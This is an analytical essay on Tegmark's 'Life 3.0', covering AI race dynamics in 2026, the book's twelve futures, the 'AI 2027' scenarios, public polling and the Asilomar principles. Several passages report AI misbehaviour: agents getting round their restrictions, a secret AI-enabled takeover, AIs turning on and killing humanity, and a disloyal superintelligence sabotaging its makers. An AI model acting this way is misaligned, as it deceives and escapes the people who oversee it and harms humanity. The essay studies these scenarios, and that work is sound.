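The story looks furthest from the world of 2026 in giving Prometheus no competitors. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two roughly tied on Epoch's general index of benchmarks, but Anthropic's model scored 17 points higher on the kind of work Epoch's own staff do. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model slightly older than the one Epoch tested. Hanson predicted modest leads like these.

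The companies behave as if their rivals were close. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if the other leading laboratories verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would just change who was ahead. A company as far ahead as the Omegas could pause for a month without losing its lead. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

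But a lead measured in months matters more as progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, a company six months ahead has an advantage that used to take a year to build. If its better AI also speeds up its own research more than its rivals' AI speeds up theirs, the gap will widen. METR estimates the acceleration at about 2 times for Anthropic alone and 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic could be starting to pull away, but the range of METR's estimates is wide enough that the difference may mean very little. Tegmark's argument that fast progress leads to a single dominant power therefore still holds, even though the very fast takeoff he assumed hasn't happened.

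### What companies can hide

The Omegas' colleagues dismiss them as harmless dreamers. Today's leading developers are harder to dismiss, because they announce their plans to automate AI research and give target dates. They also have to raise so much money that secrecy is hard to keep, since investors expect to know what they are buying. Anthropic, for example, filed to go public in 2026.

Companies do hide how far they have got. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, progress was continuing at its usual rate.

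According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The Omegas keep their new computer chips secret for the same reason.

How much secrecy a takeover needs depends on its speed. If the takeoff lasted a weekend, a company could be completely open about its aims and still surprise everyone, because the few people who knew would only have to keep quiet for two days. A slower takeoff would have to be concealed for years. The Omegas manage this with shell companies, decoy screenwriters and very good lawyers, and they have to keep it hidden from journalists, tax inspectors and former employees. Keeping the AI confined is no easier, since agents at leading companies have repeatedly got round the restrictions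 on them.

### What would settle the question

Further assessments like METR's would be the best test of speed. If the measured pace rose to four times the old rate and then to eight, while computing power grew no faster than before, Naam's claim that the loop is weak would be hard to defend and Tegmark's fast takeoff would look much more likely. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate for several years, that would favour Naam and Hanson. *TasteVal* offers a second check, because in a real takeoff the quality of models' final results should improve faster, as should the efficiency with which they reach them.

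The sign of generality to watch for is an AI that chooses its own research question, works on it for weeks without correction and produces a method that other laboratories adopt. The measure of the lead to watch is how long a second company takes to match the first, including their unreleased models. If that time stayed at a few months while progress kept accelerating, the leader's advantage in capability would grow.

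Outsiders may find these tests hard to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI and Naam both want all AI laboratories to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Naam criticises Anthropic for warning that AI may soon double its pace of progress while releasing less detailed data than OpenAI.

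## Is the list of twelve futures a sound guide?

Chapter 5 is about what people want to happen, so it can be useful even to a reader who doubts that one team will ever take over the world. Tegmark opens the chapter by admitting that "we have no idea" how the race to AGI will go, but he thinks people should work out what they want because their wishes "will affect the outcome".

The case for a list like his is that people can't steer towards a future nobody has described. Two supporters of AI safety research might agree on every grant, while one hopes for a captive machine that cures cancer and the other for a gatekeeper that stops anyone from building such a machine. They may not notice how much they disagree until someone describes both futures. Short names also help, because a critic can criticise the zookeeper scenario without first explaining it.

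Tegmark's neutrality also has some merit. If he had ranked the futures, many readers would have argued about his ranking instead of forming their own. SuperSummary points out that he never states which future he prefers. It describes the chapter as a counterweight to a culture whose visions of the future are mostly pessimistic.

### Objections from reviewers

In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, Frank Rose (2017) complains that this neutrality makes the whole exercise seem "divorced from reality", since Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of the futures. Rose acknowledges that Tegmark means the list as a challenge to readers to decide what they want, and finds this noble, if a little naive. But he loses patience when the website where readers are supposed to debate the question turns out to be full of promotional material for the book.

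Rose's complaint is fair about whether the futures are feasible, but much weaker about whether they are desirable. Readers can decide for themselves whether life under a benevolent dictator would be worth living, and a physicist has no special authority on that. But whether anybody could build such a dictator is partly a technical question, and readers could reasonably expect Tegmark's opinion on it. He sometimes gives opinions of this kind, as when he doubts that the libertarian utopia would ever come about. Yet he simply grants the benevolent dictator "quite a subtle and complex definition of human flourishing", which he credits to its makers' foresight, although he says in chapter 7 that nobody knows how to give a machine lasting goals of this kind.

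Publishers Weekly (2017) objected instead that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly beside" his admission that controlling such machines will be almost impossible. One reply is that much of the research he wants concerns a machine's goals and would be done before the machine exists. If it worked, nobody would need to hold the machine captive. "Almost impossible" also goes further than Tegmark does on this point. He treats it as an open question, which is a reason to do the research.

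The reviewer's point weakens the list more than the research. If control might be impossible, readers need a good account of how people could decide against building superintelligence. The list gives them four scenarios that no democratic government could adopt as policy: a surveillance state, an engineered plague, a secret machine that sabotages scientists, and a utopia where nobody has built superintelligence yet, for reasons that aren't explained.

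Tegmark's own institute now campaigns for a policy that was not on his 2017 list, a conditional ban on superintelligence. Hardin (2026) announces the initiative in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Its first signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. In the closest of the twelve futures, "1984", a totalitarian state enforces a permanent ban.

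In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to how Tegmark treats the descendants future. Tegmark asks whether any guarantee about the machines' behaviour after humans are gone could make readers feel good about that future. Hanson jokes that his children have never assured him they aren't just pretending to share his dreams for society, and that he will now demand proof of their absolute loyalty. He says Tegmark wants people to reject having the same relation to their descendants that their ancestors had to them.

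He is right that a guarantee is too much to ask. Most people from the year 1200 would be appalled by how their descendants live, but few of those descendants would say they should not have been born for that reason. But parents start with a lot of evidence about children. They know that a human child will feel pain, want company and die within about a century, and that other people will be around to resist if the child turns out cruel. They know none of this about a machine that only behaves like a child. It would be reasonable to ask for enough evidence to make up for what biology normally provides, which would take much more than good behaviour but less than proof of loyalty.

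Another of Hanson's remarks is more damaging to the chapter, though he makes it about a different passage. Tegmark treats birth control as a sign that people can override their genes. Hanson replies that evolution will continue and may eventually weed out the people who rebel against their genes in this way. His reply counts against Tegmark's expectation that falling birth rates alone could end humanity within a few thousand years.

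Suppose 99% of people have one child per couple and 1% have four, and that children grow up to have families the same size as their parents'. The first group halves each generation and the second doubles. After four generations the total population is down to 22% of its original size, but people from large families are the majority, and after seven it is larger than when it started. Real children often don't copy their parents, so the recovery could be far slower or might not come. Still, voluntary extinction requires nearly every group to lose interest in having children and stay that way. An enforced one-child policy would prevent the recovery, but then the machines would be causing the extinction.

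### Do the twelve work as a classification?

In a good classification, every case belongs in exactly one class. Tegmark never promised that his list would meet this standard, and he admits that it is incomplete. But readers will use the list to sort futures, so it matters how well it does that.

Many of the futures overlap. Tegmark suggests that a gatekeeper could protect an egalitarian utopia, and a world with both would belong in two classes. The benevolent dictator also does the gatekeeper's job, because it forbids anyone to build a rival superintelligence. Tegmark calls the Earth it runs "a highly enriched zoo environment", and the dictator differs from the zookeeper mainly in how well it treats people and how many it keeps. Its Earth also has a libertarian sector and a traditional farming sector, which resemble small versions of two other futures.

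The list also mixes lasting arrangements with events. The zookeeper and libertarian utopia scenarios describe ways of running a world, while conquerors and self-destruction describe ways for humanity to end. The conquerors scenario covers how people die but not what the machines do afterwards. The civilisation in the descendants scenario could be identical to the conquerors' and differ only in its history. Enslaved god describes who controls a machine, but not what kind of society they create with it.

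Some of the futures are stages on the way to others. An egalitarian utopia may produce a superintelligence and turn into something else, and a captive god may escape. Reversion ends when people rediscover technology or die out. The chapter is subtitled "The Next 10,000 Years", but by Tegmark's own account several of these worlds would end long before then.

A simpler scheme sorts futures only by whether superintelligence exists and what has happened to people. Its six categories don't overlap, and the twelve futures fall into five of them.

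| | People are in control | People exist but are not in control | People have died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | Enslaved god, gatekeeper | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper | Conquerors, descendants |
| Superintelligence does not exist | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion | None | Self-destruction |

The label "people are in control" fits 1984 only loosely, and the protector god is also a borderline case. The scheme is much cruder than Tegmark's list and would be a poor way to start a conversation, since it puts the zookeeper and the benevolent dictator in the same box. Its advantage is that it shows a gap in his list, which has no example of people losing control of their world to machines that are not superintelligent.

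### Why there are no probabilities

Tegmark's stated reason is that the outcome depends on what people choose. A forecast that the world will end up as a surveillance state might make people resist one, or give up, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. He also thinks experts know too little to be confident about any of it.

The overlaps provide another reason, which he doesn't mention. Because the twelve futures overlap and leave gaps, their probabilities need not add up to 100%. If a gatekeeper protected an egalitarian utopia, for example, both futures would have come true, so the total could exceed 100%. The probabilities would also need a date, since a world might be an egalitarian utopia in 2200 and belong to conquerors by 2300.

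But Tegmark could have said more about how likely the futures are without predicting what people will choose. For example, he could have estimated the chance that the enslaved god would last a century if most governments wanted it to. He does estimate the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war. Readers need estimates for the other futures too, because choosing which one to work for means considering both how good it would be and how likely we are to reach it and stay there. A reader who loves the egalitarian utopia but is persuaded that it would soon collapse into an intelligence explosion might do better to work for a less attractive future that would last.

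### Sorting two newer scenarios

More recent writing about AI is a harder test of the list. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about an American company that automates its own research. It has two endings, depending on what the company does when it finds signs that its AI is working against it.

In the first ending, the company carries on. Superhuman AIs in the United States and China reach an agreement, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons and hunt down the survivors with drones. This is the conquerors future. The AIs also store scans of human brains and breed human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of whatever the AI does. If those creatures count as human, the ending also partly fits the zookeeper future.

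In the second ending, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning. A small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence. Enslaved god is the closest match, but Tegmark defines that future by confinement, and nobody confines this machine. It advises the government and helps run the economy, and the committee relies on it to have the right goals. Much of what he writes about the enslaved god doesn't apply here. For example, the committee doesn't have to limit itself to inventions it could build on its own. His points about governance apply even more strongly, because nearly everything depends on what the committee wants.

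This ending also contains a second, Chinese superintelligence that is disloyal to its makers and sabotages their attempts to suppress protests. The list doesn't include a world with one obedient superintelligence and one treacherous one. Tegmark does consider rival groups that each hold a captive machine, but only for a paragraph, in which he calls the arrangement unstable before moving on to "only one enslaved AI". Of the twelve futures, only the libertarian utopia has several superintelligences as a basic feature, and they own themselves. The leading AI companies of 2026 are fairly evenly matched, so people may most need to think about rival machines under rival owners, at least for the early years.

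The other scenario is gradual and involves no takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another. Governments and companies have had to pay some attention to people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Without that need, they could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a catastrophe as permanent as extinction, and that it could happen "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities".

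This outcome is hard to find among the twelve. The conquerors future doesn't fit, because no machine decides to get rid of people, and neither does the descendants future, because nobody gives them a loving farewell. The libertarian utopia comes closest, with its land sales, falling birth rates and unemployable poor. Tegmark saw several parts of the process, but he treated them as drawbacks of a pleasant future that already had superintelligence. If the machines are good and cheap enough to replace people but not superintelligent, the result goes in the empty box of the table above.

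*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such cases differently, describing each risk by a set of properties, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI or many cause it, and whether it follows a straight chain of events. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AIs, and not following a straight chain. In its example, companies use AI widely, and people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Readers can use this method to describe a scenario that nobody has named yet, but a list of properties is much harder to picture than a scenario like Tegmark's zookeeper.

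*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two of these gradual stories, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who have lost their incomes might riot, elect governments that shut down data centres, or stop buying what the AI companies sell. Progress could then stall for decades in a poor and angry world that still had its technology, a future that is also missing from the twelve.

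### How retellings change the list

Most people will learn of the twelve futures from a summary, and the summaries aren't always accurate. Blaze Media's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) credits the list to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as if the university had made a finding. It reports a broadcast in which the host, Pat Gray, reads out twelve futures. Seven have names from the book. The other five are "cyborg enhancement", "self-preservation replacement", an "apocalyptic future", "boredom" and "oops", while the book's enslaved god, conquerors, descendants, reversion and self-destruction are missing.

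In the replacement scenario, one of the new five, AI wipes people out because they are in its way, much as the book's conquerors might. The boredom scenario turns a complaint about the benevolent dictator into a separate future. In the apocalypse scenario, a badly designed superintelligence breaks free and destroys civilisation, while in the book's self-destruction scenario people destroy it without a superintelligence. Gray also describes 1984 as a surveillance state that an AI creates.

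Conn's list for the Future of Life Institute, which uses the book's own wording, is clear about both. In the 1984 scenario, progress towards superintelligence is stopped "not by an AI" but by a human-led state. In the self-destruction scenario, nobody creates superintelligence because humanity dies out "by other means", such as nuclear war or engineered disease. Another widely read online summary makes the same two mistakes. It also describes a fair-minded AI sharing out the wealth in the egalitarian utopia, and it explains reversion as a reaction to an AI disaster, though in the book the Omegas impose it on purpose.

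These errors all skew the list toward AI. It plays a part in every one of Gray's twelve futures, and people never decide against building a superintelligence. Tegmark first asks his readers whether they want superintelligence to exist, but someone who knew only Gray's version would find no future that fits the answer "no". The book's labels partly explain the errors, since a person who hears "1984" in a list of AI futures will naturally assume that the AI is carrying out the surveillance.

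### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute has put some of Tegmark's questions to the public in two very different ways. The first was an online survey to go with the book, and the institute published the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They answered many of the questions that open chapter 5 and said which of the twelve futures they preferred. According to SuperSummary's guide to the chapter, the egalitarian utopia was the most popular.

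These people chose to take part, and many presumably did so because they already followed Tegmark or the institute. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to a self-selected group. Thousands more volunteers of the same kind would not make the result more representative.

Respondents may also have read only Conn's one-line summaries, which the institute directed them to, offering the book for anyone who wanted more detail. The summary of reversion describes a society in the style of the Amish but omits the disease that kills nearly everyone first. The summary of the egalitarian utopia leaves out its overworked robots and Tegmark's doubts about whether it would last. So the survey is weak evidence that people would still prefer the egalitarian utopia after reading the chapter.

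The second attempt was a proper opinion poll. The institute commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm selected people at random, contacted them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. Before asking their questions, the pollsters defined expert-level AI as AI that matches skilled professionals across many kinds of work, and superhuman AI as AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task.

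| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 64% |
| Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (included in the 64%) | 30% |
| Support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | 73% |
| Support an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Expect that someone will develop superhuman AI | 67% |
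| Expect that technology or government will prevent superhuman AI | 23% |

The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that only 5% want companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns on this subject, so the survey's wording deserves a close look. Its description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which seems fair. But it also included the fast-takeoff view, attributed to many researchers, that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This may have made some people more cautious.

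The answers are also less settled than the headline suggests. Since 73% supported slow development and 64% supported a pause, at least 37% must have supported both, although a country can't do both at once. Many people were probably expressing a general wish for caution. Respondents were just as divided about the reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Two-thirds thought solving the major problems of science was a good reason to build it, and almost exactly as many thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% accepted the extinction argument, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

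The pollsters didn't ask anyone to choose among the twelve futures. The 30% who never want superhuman AI might like an egalitarian utopia but hate the surveillance in 1984. The 34% who would accept it once it is proven safe might want a captive machine, a protector or a dictator. Tegmark's list is good at showing these differences. Polling a random sample of people after they had read fuller descriptions would be a much better test than either survey.

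In one poll, two-thirds of Americans expected somebody to build superhuman AI, and about the same share wanted it delayed or banned. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations and national regulators highest, and the companies now building the technology fourth, when asked who should decide whether and how to develop it. Tegmark drew up the list because he thought that what people want will affect the outcome, but many of those polled seem to doubt this.

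## The conferences, the Asilomar principles and whether the agreement held

In the book's epilogue, Tegmark describes how a few unpaid volunteers got leading AI researchers to discuss safety together. The experience ended his gloom within three years and persuaded him that people can change where AI is heading. Some readers find the chapter self-promoting, but it is also the book's one worked example of people influencing AI's direction, as it recommends. Tegmark says he wrote it on 9 January 2017, on the flight home from the second of two conferences, so he was judging what people had agreed there only days afterwards.

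### How worrying about AI became respectable

At New Year 2014, Tegmark resolved not to complain about anything without first thinking seriously about what he could do about it. By spring he had founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. After an hour-long call, Tallinn had promised up to $100,000 a year.

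About thirty students, professors and others came to the first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house. They decided that FLI's first big goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. At the time, a handful of independent thinkers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did most of the work on long-term risks, and most AI researchers took little notice. Tegmark knew some researchers who were worried but kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists. If that was the obstacle, FLI mainly needed to show worried researchers how many others shared their concern.

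The group began with an article by Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The New York Times and many other papers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, where it reached the top of the front page and led to months of press coverage.

FLI then held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It tried hard to make the event feel safe for people with reputations to protect. It chose a beach resort, charged nothing and picked the least alarming title it could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It kept journalists out, and participants promised not to reveal who had said what. Russell helped recruit well-known organisers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier for about $650 million.

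Tegmark wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working". People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree on useful research, so FLI brought a draft list of projects for them to improve. Nearly everyone then signed an open letter proposing that the field aim for beneficial intelligence, not just more intelligence. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, and volunteers checked the names by hand to remove fake ones such as "HAL 9000".

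Elon Musk paid for the research. He had warned on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Tegmark got in touch. But on 27 December, a week before the conference, Musk told him over a bad phone line, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety programme would give people a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would press on while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark persuaded him by describing the benefits of getting more AI researchers to work on the problem. After the line went dead, Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years, and wondered in the same message whether it should be $10 million.

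Musk announced the gift at the conference without naming the sum, because SpaceX, his rocket company, was two days from a launch and didn't want competing headlines. About 300 teams then applied for grants totaling around $100 million, ten times Musk's gift, and a panel of researchers chose 37 of the teams. The Open Philanthropy Project, a California charity, added money so that FLI could fund more.

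That response is the best evidence in the epilogue that the campaign worked. Hundreds of teams sent proposals even though the subject was new, the deadline was short and government agencies had offered almost no money for such research. It also suggests that many researchers were already interested but had lacked funding and permission. Over the next two years, researchers held dozens of workshops on AI safety, many of them at ordinary AI conferences. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi joked that the meetings had become boring, a clear sign that FLI had succeeded in founding a field.

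### The night Page called Musk a "specieist"

In chapter 1, Tegmark recounts an argument about AI that Larry Page and Musk had between the two conferences. It took place at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk argued into the early hours while a growing crowd listened.

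Page held that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome was almost certain to be good. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead the military to take over AI. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning he treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

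Later accounts give different dates for this. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which draws on the New York Times, places it at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday in Napa in 2015. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, the biographer Walter Isaacson places it at a birthday party in 2013. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives 2017, the year the book came out. Tegmark was there and wrote it down within two years, so his date is probably the best, unless the two men had the same quarrel more than once.

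The date became important in April 2026, when Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He co-founded the company in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and accuses its leaders of betraying that purpose. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury OpenAI exists because Page called him that name. Musk had already given FLI $10 million before the insult, so it can't be what first made him worry about AI, but it could have persuaded him that Google needed a rival.

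Musk's testimony makes Page sound far more extreme than he does in the book. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. In Tegmark's version, Page expects things to go well and never says he would accept human extinction. The two accounts are compatible if Page thought a world of flourishing machines would be a good outcome with or without people. But Musk was giving evidence in his own case, eleven years later. Tegmark had less at stake, although Musk was a major donor to his institute.

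Musk also testified that Page never spoke to him again after he hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described Musk's motives differently. He told the court that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed early on for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

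The epilogue lists the launch of OpenAI among the good news for AI safety. Musk says he helped start it because he didn't trust the people who were ahead, the same reason the Omegas have for building Prometheus.

### How 23 principles came out of one long weekend

FLI held its second conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Page and Musk came, along with economists, lawyers, philosophers and researchers from DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu.

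FLI wanted to know what, if anything, such a varied group agreed on. By then governments, universities and professional bodies had published dozens of reports about how to manage AI. Lucas Perry of FLI read all the reports his colleagues had found and extracted the recommendations. The team merged similar ones, cut the bureaucratic language and added some influential ideas that people had expressed only in talks. A month before the conference, they sent the list to the participants, then rewrote it based on their comments.

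At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most, proposed new ones, and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed everyone on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support, some of which had over 97%.

One of Tegmark's favourite principles missed the approval threshold and was left out. It advised against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings. Even after the drafters replaced the contentious word "consciousness" with "subjective experience", only 88% approved.

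Tegmark was astonished by how much people agreed, though the method made some of that agreement likely. FLI started from points that many reports shared, reworded whatever people disliked and dropped any principle that more than a tenth of participants still opposed. Requiring 90% support for each principle also didn't guarantee 90% support for the whole list. With up to 10% dissent on each of the 23 principles, every participant could have rejected two. Tegmark says, however, that most were comfortable endorsing all 23 on a sheet that he and his colleagues passed around the hall.

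The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups. The first five concern research, including how to fund it and how researchers should treat one another. The next thirteen cover ethics and values, including safety, privacy, human control and sharing the wealth that AI creates. The last five deal with longer-term issues.

| Principle | What it asks for |
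|---|---|
| 5. Race avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards |
| 18. AI arms race | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 19. Capability caution | Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself |
| 23. Common good | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity, not for one state or organisation |

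Anyone who accepts principle 19 has to take seriously the possibility of a machine like Prometheus. Principle 22 covers how its makers should handle it, and principle 23 covers whom it should serve. Both are worded loosely enough that the Omegas could sincerely sign them and then take over the world, since they confine Prometheus with great care and believe they are acting for humanity.

FLI put the list online, and signatures came quickly. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 in an early report, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The total has since reached 5,720. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, divides these into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. Hassabis, Musk, Hawking, Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Google's Jeff Dean and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all signed, as did Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and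 the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI also signed, but they did so as individuals, and their signatures did not commit their employers.

### The case that it worked

Tegmark gives two reasons for his new optimism. The first is that AI researchers had come together to face the problem. In Puerto Rico, the scariest word anyone could get into the open letter was "pitfalls". Two years later, many of the same people endorsed principles about superintelligence and existential risk, which he thinks would have been impossible in 2015. At the first conference, he had respected and somewhat feared most AI researchers, and saw them as people he needed to persuade. On the last morning at Asilomar, he watched the audience listening to a discussion of AI and law and felt "we were all on the same team".

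His second reason is that a small group had achieved this so quickly. If a "ragtag bunch of unpaid volunteers" could make a difference, he argues, a larger effort could do far more. He borrows the phrase "mindful optimism" from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who spoke at Asilomar. It means expecting good things if people plan carefully and work for them, unlike the ordinary optimism of expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. Brynjolfsson added a point from game theory, that people cooperate when they can picture a gain worth what they give up for it. Marriages and corporate mergers depend on this, as did the decision of separate American states to form one country.

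The first reason has held up well. Respectability was a modest goal, and FLI helped to reach it, although Bostrom's 2014 book and the rapid progress of AI must also deserve some credit. In 2014, American newspapers rejected an article by Stephen Hawking on the risk from AI. By 2023, according to a California Assembly analysis, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war had drawn signatures from leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

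The second reason is weaker, because the volunteers had asked for very little. A researcher gives up almost nothing by signing a letter in favour of safety research once colleagues have signed it, and may even get a grant. A company that slows down a product loses money and perhaps its lead, so persuading researchers to sign is little evidence that companies would agree to slow down.

### The case against it

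Critics call the principles vague, and FLI's own interviews with signers support that criticism. In Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), two computer scientists endorse principle 19, but their comments suggest very different research priorities. Roman Yampolskiy takes the principle to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld agrees with the wording but says "this principle bothers me", because it seems to hint that superhuman AI is coming soon. He considers that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill.

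Principle 21 has a similar weakness. Under it, efforts to reduce risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million can both sign it, although the first should be willing to spend 100,000 times as much.

Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praising motherhood, but says many have "real teeth", which readers can see by looking for statements that contradict them. Someone who says that superintelligence is impossible violates principle 19, and someone who calls research on existential risk a total waste violates principle 21. The principles therefore rule out some opinions, which was useful in 2017 because prominent people held them. But this test doesn't show whether the principles constrain conduct. Hardly anybody would say that AI teams should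 cut corners on safety, so principle 5 is easy to accept, and a team can agree with it and still cut corners.

There was also no penalty for breaking the principles, and nobody to check whether signers kept them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested another profession's code by giving 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code made no observable difference. The dilemmas were short and written, and people who have helped to write a code may take it more seriously than people who have only read one, but the result still gives reason to doubt that the Asilomar principles would have much effect without enforcement.

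The last complaint is about who was invited. The New York Times called Asilomar a "private gathering", in an article quoted in *Future of Life Institute*, an archived encyclopedia entry. Aguirre told Gizmodo that FLI wanted a very diverse set of people but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of AI developers, who understood what the systems could do. The guest list was broader than the complaint implies, and included Romero, the arms campaigner Steve Goose and two prominent critics of the technology industry, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. But FLI chose the guests, and the public had no vote. That is a reasonable way to produce a statement of what AI researchers believe, but it gives the principles much less authority as rules for everybody else.

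Musk had made perhaps the sharpest criticism before any of this began, when he told Tegmark that a safety programme might let reckless people carry on while paying lip service to it. Vague wording and a lack of enforcement matter most if he was right, because a company could cite its support for safety as a reason not to regulate it.

### California endorses the principles

California gave the 23 principles their first government endorsement on 30 August 2018, when its legislature finished adopting a resolution that supported them as guiding values for AI and for public policy. California Assembly's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors, and the state senate passed it unanimously.

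The resolution created no rules. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the vote historic but acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said it would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI. In the same announcement, FLI's policy lead, Jessica Cussins, said the world needed new norms to counteract dangerous races. These aims contradict each other, but nobody seems to have minded, and the vote was unanimous.

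Five years later, legislators reintroduced the resolution in nearly the same words. The new version, the California Assembly's *ACR 96* (2023), passed the lower house 74 to 0 and then went to a senate committee. Legislators would have had less reason to endorse the principles again if the first endorsement had led to laws putting them into effect.

### Racing

By 2026, several of the people in the book's two conference photographs were running competing AI companies. Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman runs AI at Microsoft. Musk founded xAI, which SpaceX has since bought. In *AI Book Club discussion recording of 'Life 3.0'*, Johnson (2026) introduces a conversation about how the principles fare against the "relentless market pressures" of an AI arms race.

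OpenAI's history illustrates this pressure. Roytburg reports that by 2017, the year of Asilomar, its founders had realised that advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise, and were discussing a for-profit arm. Altman testified that a for-profit arm was the only way to raise enough money to build AI that was powerful and safe. If he is right, a laboratory that wants to influence how AI turns out has to remain among the leaders, and to do that it must raise billions from investors who want a return.

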